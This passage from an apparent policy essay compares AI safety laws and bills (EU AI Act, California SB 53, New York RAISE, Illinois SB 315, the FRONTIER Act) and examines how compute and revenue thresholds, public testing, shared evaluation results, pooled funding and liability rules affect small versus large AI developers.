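### Does any of them require proof?

No law or bill in the table requires developers to prove that a model is below a threshold before releasing it. The state laws require disclosure, and Illinois also requires an audit of whether the company complies with the law and its own framework. An auditor could find that a company had fully followed its framework without knowing whether the model was below a threshold.

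The EU's law lets a developer whose model is over the compute threshold argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the developer. If the European Commission finds the argument poorly supported, the extra duties remain, but the developer can still sell the model.

SB 1047 would have forbidden developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. However, each developer would have assessed its own model's risk, and the attorney general would have had to go to court to show that the assessment was wrong.

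The top tier of the FRONTIER Act comes closest to a demand for proof. The verifier would assess whether the developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model well above a capability threshold could pass if it was useful enough and the safeguards were good. The verifier would have reason to demand plenty of evidence, because the government would have to revoke the verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer didn't carry out.

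Even so, the verifier has no veto under the bill, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend the model provisionally for 45 days or, after making a written finding, for 90 days. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order, so the government would lose if the evidence was inconclusive.

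Neither the United States nor the EU requires regulators to approve AI models. Critics of existing laws therefore have to argue either that disclosure and audits are too expensive for small developers or that these laws will lead to stricter ones.

### Four developers under these laws

The hypothetical developers from the cost comparison show how much the exemptions matter. Suppose the large company has spent $30 billion on AI in three years and the medium company has spent $600 million. Each has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, while the startup and the university group have stayed well below 10²⁵.

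| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, $50 billion revenue | Testing and risk reduction | Framework and risk summaries | The same, plus a yearly audit | Framework, audit and verifier |
| Medium company, $500 million revenue | Testing and risk reduction | Short report | Short report | Report on abilities and risks |
| Startup, $20 million budget | Basic documentation | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
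| University group, $1 million budget | Nothing for pure research | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The startup and the university group are exempt from almost all the requirements, so premise 3 is false for them under these laws. If the laws raise any developers' costs relative to their rivals', they mostly raise the incumbents'. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, although a competitor with $400 million in revenue wouldn't need an audit. Their support is therefore hard to explain as an attempt to burden smaller rivals. They may have wanted to prevent a stricter law or to encourage a single national standard.

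The medium company, with revenue of exactly $500 million, will become a large frontier developer in Illinois if it earns one more dollar, because the state laws apply the heavier duties to revenue "in excess of" that amount. It is already treated like the large company in the EU, because the EU's compute threshold does not depend on revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would need no audit until its AI spending reached $1 billion over three years. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audits, so a company with revenue of $600 million and modest AI spending would no longer need the audit that Illinois now requires. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's reworked version would override only less stringent state laws.

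The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. This currently changes very little, since universities almost never train models with 10²⁶ operations.

The choice of threshold could matter more for people who adapt other developers' models. The state laws count the computation in the original training run together with any later fine-tuning. If a startup spends $50,000 adapting an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the result is arguably a frontier model and the startup a frontier developer. New York's wording makes this reading less likely, because it refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". Illinois's law has no such phrase. The startup would owe only a short report in Illinois, but if a future law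 required testing under the same definition, complying could cost far more than the $50,000 spent on the model. SB 1047's $10 million threshold for modified models would have clearly exempted the startup.

### When computation gets cheaper

Fixed compute thresholds apply to more developers as computing prices fall, which was Ng's objection. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* likewise says that Illinois's thresholds may capture more companies. To see how quickly this could happen, suppose that 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million in 2023 and that the price of an operation halves every two years.

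| Year | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $100 million | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 2025 | $50 million | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| 2027 | $25 million | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2029 | $12.5 million | 8 × 10²⁶ |

By 2029 the startup could cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but only by spending most of a year's budget on one training run. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth as high, and the computing needed to reach it already costs only about $3.5 million. But developers also pay for staff, data and failed experiments, and Arcee's $20 million model would have needed about 128 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10²⁵ operations. The EU's threshold is therefore still some way above what a startup can easily reach.

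A combined test deals with this problem. Under SB 1047's final wording, a model was covered only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, so the effective threshold would have risen as computing got cheaper. In the example, the law would exempt any model trained in 2029 with fewer than 8 × 10²⁶ operations. This protects followers very well, but the exempted models could be trained with up to eight times the bill's 10²⁶ operations, and better training methods would make them more capable still.

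### Capable models that stay below the line

A model can also be more capable than its training computation suggests. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1, first released in September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto. OpenAI trained it to reason before answering, and it performs better with more time to do so. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

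The danger from a model below the threshold depends partly on how much its user spends running it. In AISI's cyber tests, models solved more tasks when given a higher token limit, without further training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a developer can run dozens or hundreds of small models together, none of them above the threshold.

Distillation, or training a small model on a larger model's answers, also makes small models more capable. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled models using about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. It reported that one of them, with 32 billion parameters, beat o1-mini on most of the reasoning tests it listed. That model started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which had trained on roughly 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that original training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the EU's threshold.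 The tests covered mathematics, science and coding rather than dangerous abilities, but distillation is not limited to harmless subjects.

Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether regulators should count the computation used to produce those answers. They also ask whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether, if a model keeps learning after release, all the computing power its users consume is part of its training. States could resolve these questions differently, so the same model might be subject to the law in New York but not in Illinois.

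Developers can take advantage of the uncertainty. A company planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations could cut it by 5 per cent, lose hardly any performance and fall outside the law. Regulators who suspect this would have to inspect training records, which costs them and the developer money without making any model safer.

### Dangerous models from small developers

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. In the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he warned that this focus could give the public a false sense of security and that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

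Newsom was right that a small model can be dangerous. A model trained on biological data might help design a pathogen without being able to hold a conversation, and training it would take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. But the obvious remedy, testing small models too, would burden the same developers that critics of SB 1047 wanted to protect. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53 with the same compute threshold. He seems to have found it acceptable to leave out small but dangerous models in a law that mainly requires disclosure.

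For general models, the richest developers will usually reach a dangerous ability first, and an exempt developer will follow, perhaps half a year later. The exemption is safer if that delay makes the ability less dangerous. Software companies, for example, might use the leading models to find and fix flaws before exempt developers catch up. Nobody can make the population resistant to a new virus in six months, so exempting those developers is considerably riskier in biology.

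The exemptions may not last. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly includes a finding that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

### Companies that stop at the line

An exemption also gives companies a reason to stay small. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009), Gao, Wu and Zimmerman studied American companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened financial reporting. Regulators kept postponing the act's expensive rules on internal controls for companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million. Compared with control firms, the exempt companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. They also released more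 bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which tend to keep a share price down. This suggests that some of them deliberately stayed under $75 million.

Many French labor laws begin to apply when a company reaches 50 employees, and the number of companies drops sharply at that size. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that the rules had the same effect as a 2.3 per cent tax on labor. It estimates the total loss at 3.4 per cent of GDP given how slowly French wages adjust, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. Both GDP figures depend heavily on the economic model, so the sharp drop at 50 employees is the more secure finding.

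In their estimates, workers lost most, large companies lost somewhat less, and small companies gained. An exemption can therefore help small companies without producing strong competitors. If the startups that would have challenged Google stop growing at $499 million in revenue, there will be many AI companies but no serious challenger. An exemption itself can entrench incumbents this way. This fits Trebbi and colleagues' finding that compliance costs weigh most heavily on American firms of about 500 employees, which have outgrown most exemptions.

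Whether AI companies would behave this way depends on how fast they grow. Suppose crossing the $500 million threshold costs a company $7.2 million a year, and it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. It would need another $36 million in revenue to cover that cost, so it would be better off just below $500 million than anywhere between $500 million and $536 million. A company growing by 50 per cent a year would pass through that range in about two months, so the threshold would barely affect its decisions. One growing by 3 per cent a year would take more than two years, and might well delay crossing the threshold.

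Most AI companies that matter to competition grow quickly, so revenue thresholds probably discourage growth less than the French rule does. Compute thresholds may cause more trouble because a company can stay under one by making its next model slightly smaller without giving up any customers.

### Tiers, delays and updates

Tiers replace one large increase in duties with several smaller ones, though each extra tier adds another threshold for companies to stay under. An earlier draft of the federal legislation had a single tier with heavy duties. It would have required companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The FRONTIER Act reserves its licensed verifiers for much larger companies and requires an ordinary yearly audit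 in the middle tier.

The 36-month period prevents a company from leaving a tier because of one bad year, and it gives a fast-growing newcomer time to prepare. But a laboratory that spends $4 billion a year on AI takes two and a half years to reach the $10 billion that the top tier requires, and it could train several frontier models before then without a verifier. If it has sold almost nothing, it remains in the lowest tier however much it spends.

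Phased duties give a company that has just outgrown an exemption time to comply. Illinois allows 90 days before the auditing duty begins, and the FRONTIER Act would allow the same for a framework and an audit. That is enough time to write a document and find an auditor, if good auditors are available. The trade group TechNet complained to Illinois legislators that private auditors would make highly subjective judgements without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that both small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Ninety days would be far too short for a biology trial like Active Site's, which took more than a year to set up.

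*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes a more ambitious delay called an automatability trigger. The legislature would pass a rule immediately, but it would take effect only once AI tools had brought the cost of complying below a stated level. Small developers would avoid the years when compliance is expensive, but the rule would not protect the public during that time. Laboratory trials with human participants might also never become cheap enough to meet the threshold. The trigger works much better for cyber tests and paperwork than for biology tests.

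Governments can also update the thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official review them at least every two years to account for better algorithms, cheaper hardware and inflation, but the official could only raise them. That makes sense if the worry is that cheaper computing will bring harmless companies under the law. But if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computation, the compute threshold should fall, and only Congress could lower it. The European Commission has more freedom. It can change the EU's threshold and can also designate an individual model below it as risky, so a developer below the threshold can be less sure of staying exempt.

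### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies based on their activity. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Regulators could then examine everything a covered company does at the frontier, including how it guards secrets and uses models internally.

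Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal has an advantage over the state laws. Those laws have a revenue threshold, but the safety framework that a large developer publishes has to cover only its models above 10²⁶ operations, so a company the size of OpenAI could release a model like o1-mini without including it. Under the proposal, regulators could ask about a model without first settling how much computation went into it. The proposal would also cover a well-funded laboratory with no revenue.

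They also argue that frontier companies change more slowly than their models, and that officials without a technical background can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. Financial regulation often focuses on the company because a bank's products change quickly and one bad process can make a safe product risky, whereas drug regulation focuses on the individual product. They count only five to ten frontier companies in the United States, few enough for a regulator with limited staff to know well.

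A law could instead base its duties on whether a model has a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would discourage companies from looking for such abilities, since finding one would bring new duties. This objection is very strong against a law whose duties start only after someone finds the ability. It is weaker if developers must prove that the ability is absent, because a company that doesn't look has no proof. But then regulators have to judge whether developers tried hard enough to elicit the ability, and every developer that wants to release a model has to pay for some of this testing.

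An entity threshold exempts even dangerous models if their developers fall below it. Arcee would not have to test its next model even if that model could plan a serious cyberattack. A spending threshold of $1 billion a year would also exempt most developers that publish weights after adapting someone else's model, although showing that published weights are safe takes more work than testing a closed model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a smaller role for rules about models and uses alongside entity-based regulation.

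### A threshold low enough for biology

Lawmakers could add a lower threshold for fields where small models may be dangerous. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million in 2023, then 10²³ cost about $100,000. The university group with a $1 million annual budget could afford that, as could many similar groups. Reporting the model to the government would cost them very little, so a low threshold did no great harm to competition under Biden's order. A duty to prove that the model was below a capability threshold would be a much heavier burden, because a single human trial at Active Site's price would cost nearly twice the university group's annual budget.

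Exempting the group would let it continue its research and publish its model, but nobody would have to check whether the model could help design a pathogen. Raising the threshold to 10²⁴ operations would exempt more laboratories and leave more biological models unchecked. No threshold can both spare a small laboratory the cost of testing and ensure that its model is tested, unless someone else pays.

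## Public testing, shared results and cheaper proof

A law can leave the burden of proof on the developer and have somebody else pay for the evidence. In some civil cases, the claimant has to prove the claim while legal aid pays for the lawyer. Under such a testing law, a startup would still have to hold back its model if the evidence was inconclusive, but it wouldn't have to raise the money for a biology trial.

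A developer can still fail a free test, so the startup that hoped to earn $15 million from a $10 million model would need a better than two-in-three chance of passing to make the project worthwhile. Publicly funded testing therefore helps most when developers are fairly sure that their models are below the threshold but can't afford to show it. A clear statement of what evidence the regulator will accept may help other developers more.

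### What the public testers offer

Britain's AISI is probably the best-equipped government tester. It says it has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models for dangerous abilities and tries to break their safeguards, usually under voluntary arrangements with the developers. When the British government set up the institute in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator or declare any system safe, so a developer that needed a certificate of below-threshold status couldn't get one there.

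CAISI, its American counterpart, has had much less money. Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. Mehta reports that in 2025 the government redirected CAISI toward standards and innovation and focused its evaluations on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily given CAISI access to their models.

The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. It can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it to check that the developer is complying with the AI Act or to investigate a serious risk. The Commission has said the office has more than 125 staff, but they include lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and they do much more than testing. In 2025 the office offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with safety evaluations.

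Small developers can't book a test with AISI, CAISI or the AI Office. A startup can ask AISI or CAISI to examine its model, but either can refuse. The AI Office tests models to enforce the law.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. If ten people spent that long on each model, a public service with 100 testers who did nothing else could evaluate somewhat more than 100 models a year. That would easily cover the developers near the frontier, but less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the models people have adapted from Qwen.

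Waiting for a free public test could cost a small developer more than paying for the test itself. A three-month wait would cost the $20 million startup $5 million, over twice the price of Active Site's trial. A tester that cares about safety will start with the most capable models, which mostly belong to the richest companies, so Google might get its result in March while the startup waits until September. A public service would need deadlines, or places reserved for small developers, to avoid helping incumbents most. It could also charge large companies the full price.

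Relying on one agency also exposes developers to politics. Mehta cites a warning from finance, where American officials tightened the process for designating systemically important firms in 2023 and proposed partly reversing that change in 2026. If a law accepted only the government's own test, a cut to the agency's budget would delay every release that needed the test. Accepting tests by approved private laboratories would give developers an alternative, though a small developer might have to pay for it.

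### The developer still has work to do

Outside testers can't do everything themselves. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers often have only black-box access, meaning they can send the model requests and read its answers but can't examine or retrain it. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers miss fewer dangerous abilities when they can see the model's internal workings, fine-tune it and read the developer's own test results.

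Mehta's proposed measure of testing effort counts an hour with full access to a model and its weights as one hour, and an hour with ordinary black-box access as 0.2. A tester with black-box access would therefore need 500 hours to match 100 hours with full access. Mehta describes these values as placeholders, so they only illustrate the problem.

To provide that access, the developer's staff must set up secure connections, explain how the model works and answer questions. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says partnerships with government work best when technical teams cooperate closely. Anthropic can spare engineers for this work far more easily than a company of 30 people can. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms to shorten negotiations and having a single member of staff coordinate the evaluation.

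Public testing may suit small open-weight developers best, as long as it happens before publication. Because they are about to publish their weights anyway, they can hand them to a tester without the worry about leaks that a company with secret weights would have.

### Free tools, public computing and shared results

AISI's free Inspect software, released in 2024, runs sets of test tasks, lets the model use tools in an isolated environment and records what happens. A startup that uses it doesn't have to build its own testing system. The startup still needs good tasks, including the sensitive ones that testers keep private, and people who can tell whether the results reflect the model's full ability.

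Governments can also lend computing power. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource has provided it to researchers since 2024, mainly at universities and other nonprofit institutions. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, with a report due by January 2027. Either program could help cover the cost of the university group's cyber tests, but would help little with a biology trial, where most of the cost is for staff and a laboratory.

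Developers could save more by not repeating work others have done. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes how an AI company pays for a set of tests, an academic group pays to reproduce some of them, and then an auditor and a journalist each pay again. They can't reuse one another's work because the results usually appear as a single score, without the prompts, tools or individual answers.

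The EvalEval Coalition's remedy is Every Eval Ever, a common format for detailed results. It comes with software that checks the files and converts records from existing tools, including Inspect. Dozens of contributors have put results in its public repository. The article claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shortening benchmarks combined. That seems optimistic, because using a result twice halves its cost per use at best, and shortening an agent test can save more.

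Results of danger tests are also harder to share, since a full record of a successful cyberattack would be useful to criminals. A government tester could keep such records and show them only to people it had vetted. A startup would still have to run its own model on the tasks, but it would save the cost of running older models for comparison.

### When one model's test counts for another

Letting developers rely on existing results goes further, because a developer can then cite a test of another model in place of some of its own tests. The EU's voluntary Code has a detailed rule for this. The European Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

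Under the Code, a company may classify its model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk, such as cyberattack. The reference model must have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, and there must be no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
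- It scores no higher than the reference on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or a small gain that adds no material risk.
- The company knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

A company that meets these conditions doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk before or after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the report updates that the Code otherwise requires every six months for its most capable models. The rule removes an expensive part of the proof, but the company still bears the burden of proof. It has to evaluate the model itself and explain to the AI Office why the comparison holds.

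Established companies can use this rule much more easily than newcomers. The European Commission requires a company to have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model. The Code assumes a company has this visibility into its own models. With another developer's model, it is sure to qualify only if it has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights. OpenAI can compare each new model with its last one, but a startup releasing its first model has no predecessor to cite, and OpenAI is unlikely to give it the weights of a closed model.

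An open-weight model from before July 2025 may be the startup's best option, because it need not have passed an assessment. But the startup might still know too little about how the developer trained it, and the model becomes less useful for comparison every month. The AI Office could solve this by making the comparison itself, since it receives the companies' confidential reports and would not have to show them to the startup.

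Other parts of the Code do more for small firms, which may give less detail in their reports and put one board member in charge of risk where a larger company would need a committee. If they ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation, it "may provide support or resources", but it doesn't have to. Any company that searches early and still finds no qualified evaluator can go ahead without one if it counts the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty. METR (2025) has published a free safety framework template based mainly on the Code.

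How much one model's test reveals about another depends on what they have in common. An unmodified copy on another company's servers has the same abilities, although the host may give it better tools. A version that a law firm retrained on contracts has probably not learned any virology, and a cheap screening test can check whether it has. If a biotechnology startup retrained the same model on laboratory records, it may have changed exactly what the original test measured. Models trained separately by different companies may get the same benchmark score and still differ on tasks the benchmark leaves out.

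Relying on a reference model also spreads testing mistakes. If researchers find that the original testers failed to draw out the reference model's full capabilities, every model that relied on it loses that evidence at once. The Code then gives each company six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. In that time a company could restrict access to a closed model, but it could not recall published weights.

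### Medicines, pesticides and chemicals

Regulators of other products have for decades let companies rely on each other's test results, under different rules about who pays. Since 1984, American law has let the maker of a generic medicine rely on the original manufacturer's clinical trials. The generic maker has to show that its product contains the same active ingredient and delivers it to the body at a similar rate and in a similar amount, usually through a small study of healthy volunteers. It pays the original manufacturer nothing, but if the original medicine's active ingredient was new, it normally has to wait five years before it can apply. Generics rose from about 19 per cent of American prescriptions in 1984 to about 90 per cent now. Insurers and state laws that encourage pharmacists to substitute generics also contributed, but most of these products could not have existed if each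 had needed its own full trials.

Under American pesticide law, a company that produces the studies on a new active ingredient has exclusive use of them for ten years. After that, a rival can cite studies that are less than 15 years old if it offers to compensate the company, and an arbitrator sets the amount if the two can't agree. The regulator doesn't have to wait for the arbitrator's decision, so a dispute over payment need not delay the rival's product.

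The EU's chemicals law, REACH, makes companies cooperate earlier. Companies that make or import the same substance generally register it jointly, and they must share the results of tests on vertebrate animals. They must divide the costs in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way, and each pays only for the information its own registration requires. Companies have to provide less information about substances they make or import in small quantities.

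A five-year wait would be absurd for AI, since most models are out of date long before then. But if followers could rely on a test immediately and for free, each developer would have a reason to wait for somebody else to pay for it. The pesticide rule on compensation deals with this best, especially if followers can release their models while the arbitrator decides what they owe, but an AI version would have to drop the ten years of exclusive use. The hard part is deciding what counts as the same product, because two separately trained models are never the same in the way that two companies' chemicals can be.

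### One study for five developers

Suppose a biology trial has $2 million of fixed costs, plus $100,000 for each model the participants can use. Five developers who ran separate trials would pay $2.1 million each, or $10.5 million in total. One shared trial would cost $2.5 million. The table shows three ways to divide that bill among the four hypothetical developers from earlier and an open-weight company with $50 million. Size is measured by revenue or budget.

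| Developer | Equal shares | Whole bill by size | $100,000 each, the rest by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, $50 billion | $500,000 | $2,472,000 | $2,077,000 |
| Medium company, $500 million | $500,000 | $24,700 | $119,800 |
| Open-weight company, $50 million | $500,000 | $2,500 | $102,000 |
| Startup, $20 million | $500,000 | $1,000 | $100,800 |
| University group, $1 million | $500,000 | $50 | $100,000 |

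With equal shares, the large company saves $1.6 million and hardly notices what it pays. The startup spends 2.5 per cent of its budget, which it can probably manage. The university group would have to spend half its budget, so it drops out, and the other four then pay $600,000 each.

If the developers split the whole bill by size, the three smallest pay almost nothing. But the large company would pay $372,000 more than it would for its own trial, so it leaves if it can. The medium company's share then rises to just over $2.1 million, which gives it a reason to leave too.

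The split in the last column avoids this. Each developer covers the extra cost of its own model, and they divide only the $2 million of fixed costs by size. No share can exceed the full $2 million, so no developer pays more than it would alone. The university group still has to find a tenth of its annual budget, and might need a grant.

The large company has little reason to agree even to this, because it saves only about $23,000 and helps four competitors reach the market. Hviid and Olczak's theory suggests that it might prefer an expensive test that its rivals can't afford. A voluntary scheme could therefore fail where sharing would help competition most, which is an argument for making sharing compulsory, as the EU does for chemicals.

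The saving also depends on letting participants use all five models. If they do no better than people with only the internet, that is useful evidence about every model. If they do much better, nobody can tell which model helped, and the startup's model may fail the test because of the large company's model. Giving each model its own group would solve this, but the trial would need six groups, including one with only the internet, compared with ten for five separate trials. Sharing would then reduce the number of participants by 40 per cent, which is still worthwhile but far less than the 76 per cent saving on the bill in the example.

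Competitors who plan a trial together also learn each other's expected release dates. An independent organiser could keep those dates confidential, which would make it harder for companies to use the trial to coordinate a delay.

### Paying into a common fund

Developers would not have to negotiate over every study if there were a permanent fund. In 2023, Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability* called for more funding for evaluation research. The Tribune traces Anthropic's preference for pooled or government funding to the company's June 2026 policy framework. When Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, it acknowledged that independent evaluation still had no settled funding system.

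Whether a pool would help small developers depends on who pays into it. With a levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue, the large company would pay $50 million a year, the medium one $500,000, and a startup with sales of $5 million would pay $5,000. The large company's contribution alone would pay for 26 trials at Active Site's price. A flat charge per model would put most of the burden back on small developers. A levy on revenue would miss a laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell, so lawmakers might base the levy on AI spending instead.

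Both kinds of fee already exist. The US agency that supervises national banks bases their fees on their assets. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a new drug application that includes clinical data, but it can waive the fee for a small company's first application.

Anthropic's preference could serve its own interests as well as the public's, because it now pays for embedded evaluation itself and a pool would make its competitors contribute. "Pooled" funding could mean a levy based on size, which would fall most heavily on Anthropic and companies at least as rich, or an equal charge for every company, which would shift some of Anthropic's costs onto startups.

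A tester that relies on fees from a few companies may be afraid to upset them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders could to some extent choose their federal supervisor, and the supervisors depended on their fees. In 2007 the mortgage company Countrywide switched to a supervisor that critics considered more lenient. A compulsory levy reduces this danger if the companies that pay can't choose the tester or withhold the money. The researchers who wrote to AI companies in September 2026 also wanted to forbid payments that depend on an evaluator's findings.

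Who controls the fund also matters, because if the largest contributors decided which tests to develop, they could choose the ones their own staff already run. The Straits Times reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. Some testers may not need company money. Anthropic is discussing embedded evaluation with METR, which would use its own funds.

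### Letting AI do the testing

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Institute for Law and AI, proposes an automatability trigger, which would suspend a duty until AI can perform it cheaply. This could limit the cost of proof without a subsidy.

The paper gives a sample law to show how this would work. The law would penalise the unauthorised export of certain models that cost more than $10 million to train. It would cover a model if access to it raised an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50 per cent, or cut the cost by 50 per cent, compared with using the internet. The duty would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could identify such models. That system would have to:

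- wrongly flag no more than 1 per cent of harmless models and miss no more than 1 per cent of dangerous ones
- be available to every regulated company on fair terms
- cost no more than $10,000 for each model
- produce a summary that a person could easily check

All these figures are placeholders, but a $10,000 test would cost the university group 1 per cent of its annual budget and the startup 0.05 per cent. This rule would limit the price itself, whereas a revenue threshold can only exempt developers from paying a high one.

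The accuracy requirement would be very difficult to meet in biology. Officials would have to try the system on 299 models known to be dangerous, without a single miss, to show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of dangerous models. Nobody has 299 such models. If proving each one dangerous required a human trial, the trials would cost about $570 million at Active Site's price. The Secretary would have to accept much weaker evidence or leave the duty suspended indefinitely. Cyber tests are more promising, because a computer can check whether an attack worked.

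Human trials, physical security and waiting periods would remain expensive even with excellent AI. If a law makes developers wait six months before publishing a model's weights so that others can prepare, faster testing doesn't shorten the wait.

The paper acknowledges that dangerous abilities may arrive before the tools that make compliance cheap. This seems likely in biology, since a system that can judge whether another model would help a beginner make a virus probably needs much of the same knowledge. A legislature could limit the risk by imposing the duty on the richest companies immediately and on everyone else once the trigger is met. It would also have to decide how much to trust one official, because a Secretary who disliked the law could keep finding that the tools weren't good enough.

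The paper also suggests treating proper use of an approved tool as evidence that a developer has complied. This could help a startup as much as the lower price, because the startup would know how officials would judge its model before training it. The paper calls for several companies to sell such tools, so that none can charge a monopoly price. If the best tools came from OpenAI or Google, a startup might also have to let a competitor's system examine its unreleased model.

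## Whether other rules would favour large companies less

Subsidies, shared results and cheap testing tools all leave the burden of proof on the developer. The first half of premise 5 is that some other rule would harm competition less. Whether a rule favours large companies depends on who pays, whether the cost is fixed or grows with sales, and who can stay in business while the outcome is uncertain. This comparison covers only competition, and a rule that is easier on small developers may still be worse for the public.

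### When the regulator has to prove danger

If the regulator must prove that a model is dangerous, the government pays for the tests, and the developer can release the model if the result is inconclusive. Proving danger often costs less than proving safety. At $10 a run, it costs $350 to show with 95 per cent confidence that a model succeeds more than 1 per cent of the time, if it succeeds twice in 35 runs. Showing with the same confidence that it succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time takes 299 runs without a success, which cost about $3,000. But a biology trial costs a government as much as it costs a startup. The $10 million that Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor in 2024 would have paid for only five trials at Active Site's price, so the regulator would probably leave many models near a biological threshold unchallenged.

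Putting the burden of proof on the regulator could change the decision of the startup that hopes to earn $15 million from a model that costs $10 million. When the startup had to prove safety, it had a 60 per cent chance of passing, so its expected earnings were $9 million and it stayed out of the market. Suppose that most of its 40 per cent chance of failing comes from inconclusive results, and that officials have only a 5 per cent chance of proving the model dangerous. With the burden on the regulator, its expected earnings rise to $14.25 million, and it goes ahead.

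The startup still has to defend itself if officials challenge its model. If lawyers and expert witnesses cost $3 million, a dispute takes 15 per cent of the startup's budget and 0.006 per cent of the large company's revenue. This is a fixed cost too, but only developers in a dispute pay it. Many startups would withdraw the model rather than defend it, even if they expected to win.

Large companies do contest official findings. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Anthropic sued the US Department of Defense for labeling it a supply chain risk, a label that bars defense contractors from using its technology. The dispute began over military uses of Anthropic's models, not a danger test, but few startups could afford such a lawsuit.

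A regulator with few staff might therefore prefer to pursue small companies. If a case against a startup takes two officials three months and a case against Google takes ten officials two years, the regulator can bring 40 startup cases with the staff time needed for one against Google. An agency that cares about reducing risk would still go after Google if Google had the more dangerous model, but one that has to show Congress a list of successful cases might choose the startups instead.

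Open-weight developers would be the easiest to investigate. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without its maker's help, but would need Anthropic's cooperation to examine a closed model as thoroughly. Even so, this rule would probably keep out far fewer small developers than one requiring developers to prove their models are safe.

### Audits are fixed, but does liability grow with sales?

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, argued in Townhall in September 2026 that a large company absorbs the fixed cost of audits easily and a startup can't, whereas "Liability scales with what a product does". He noted that Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier did not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic money. (Erickson says that Anthropic's Claude wrote the column, with only a few edits from him.)

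For common, modest harms, he is mostly right. Suppose a chatbot's bad advice causes an average of $1 of damage per user each year, and courts make its developer pay. A company with 100 million users owes $100 million a year, and one with 1,000 users owes $1,000. If both earn the same amount from each user, they pay the same share of their revenue.

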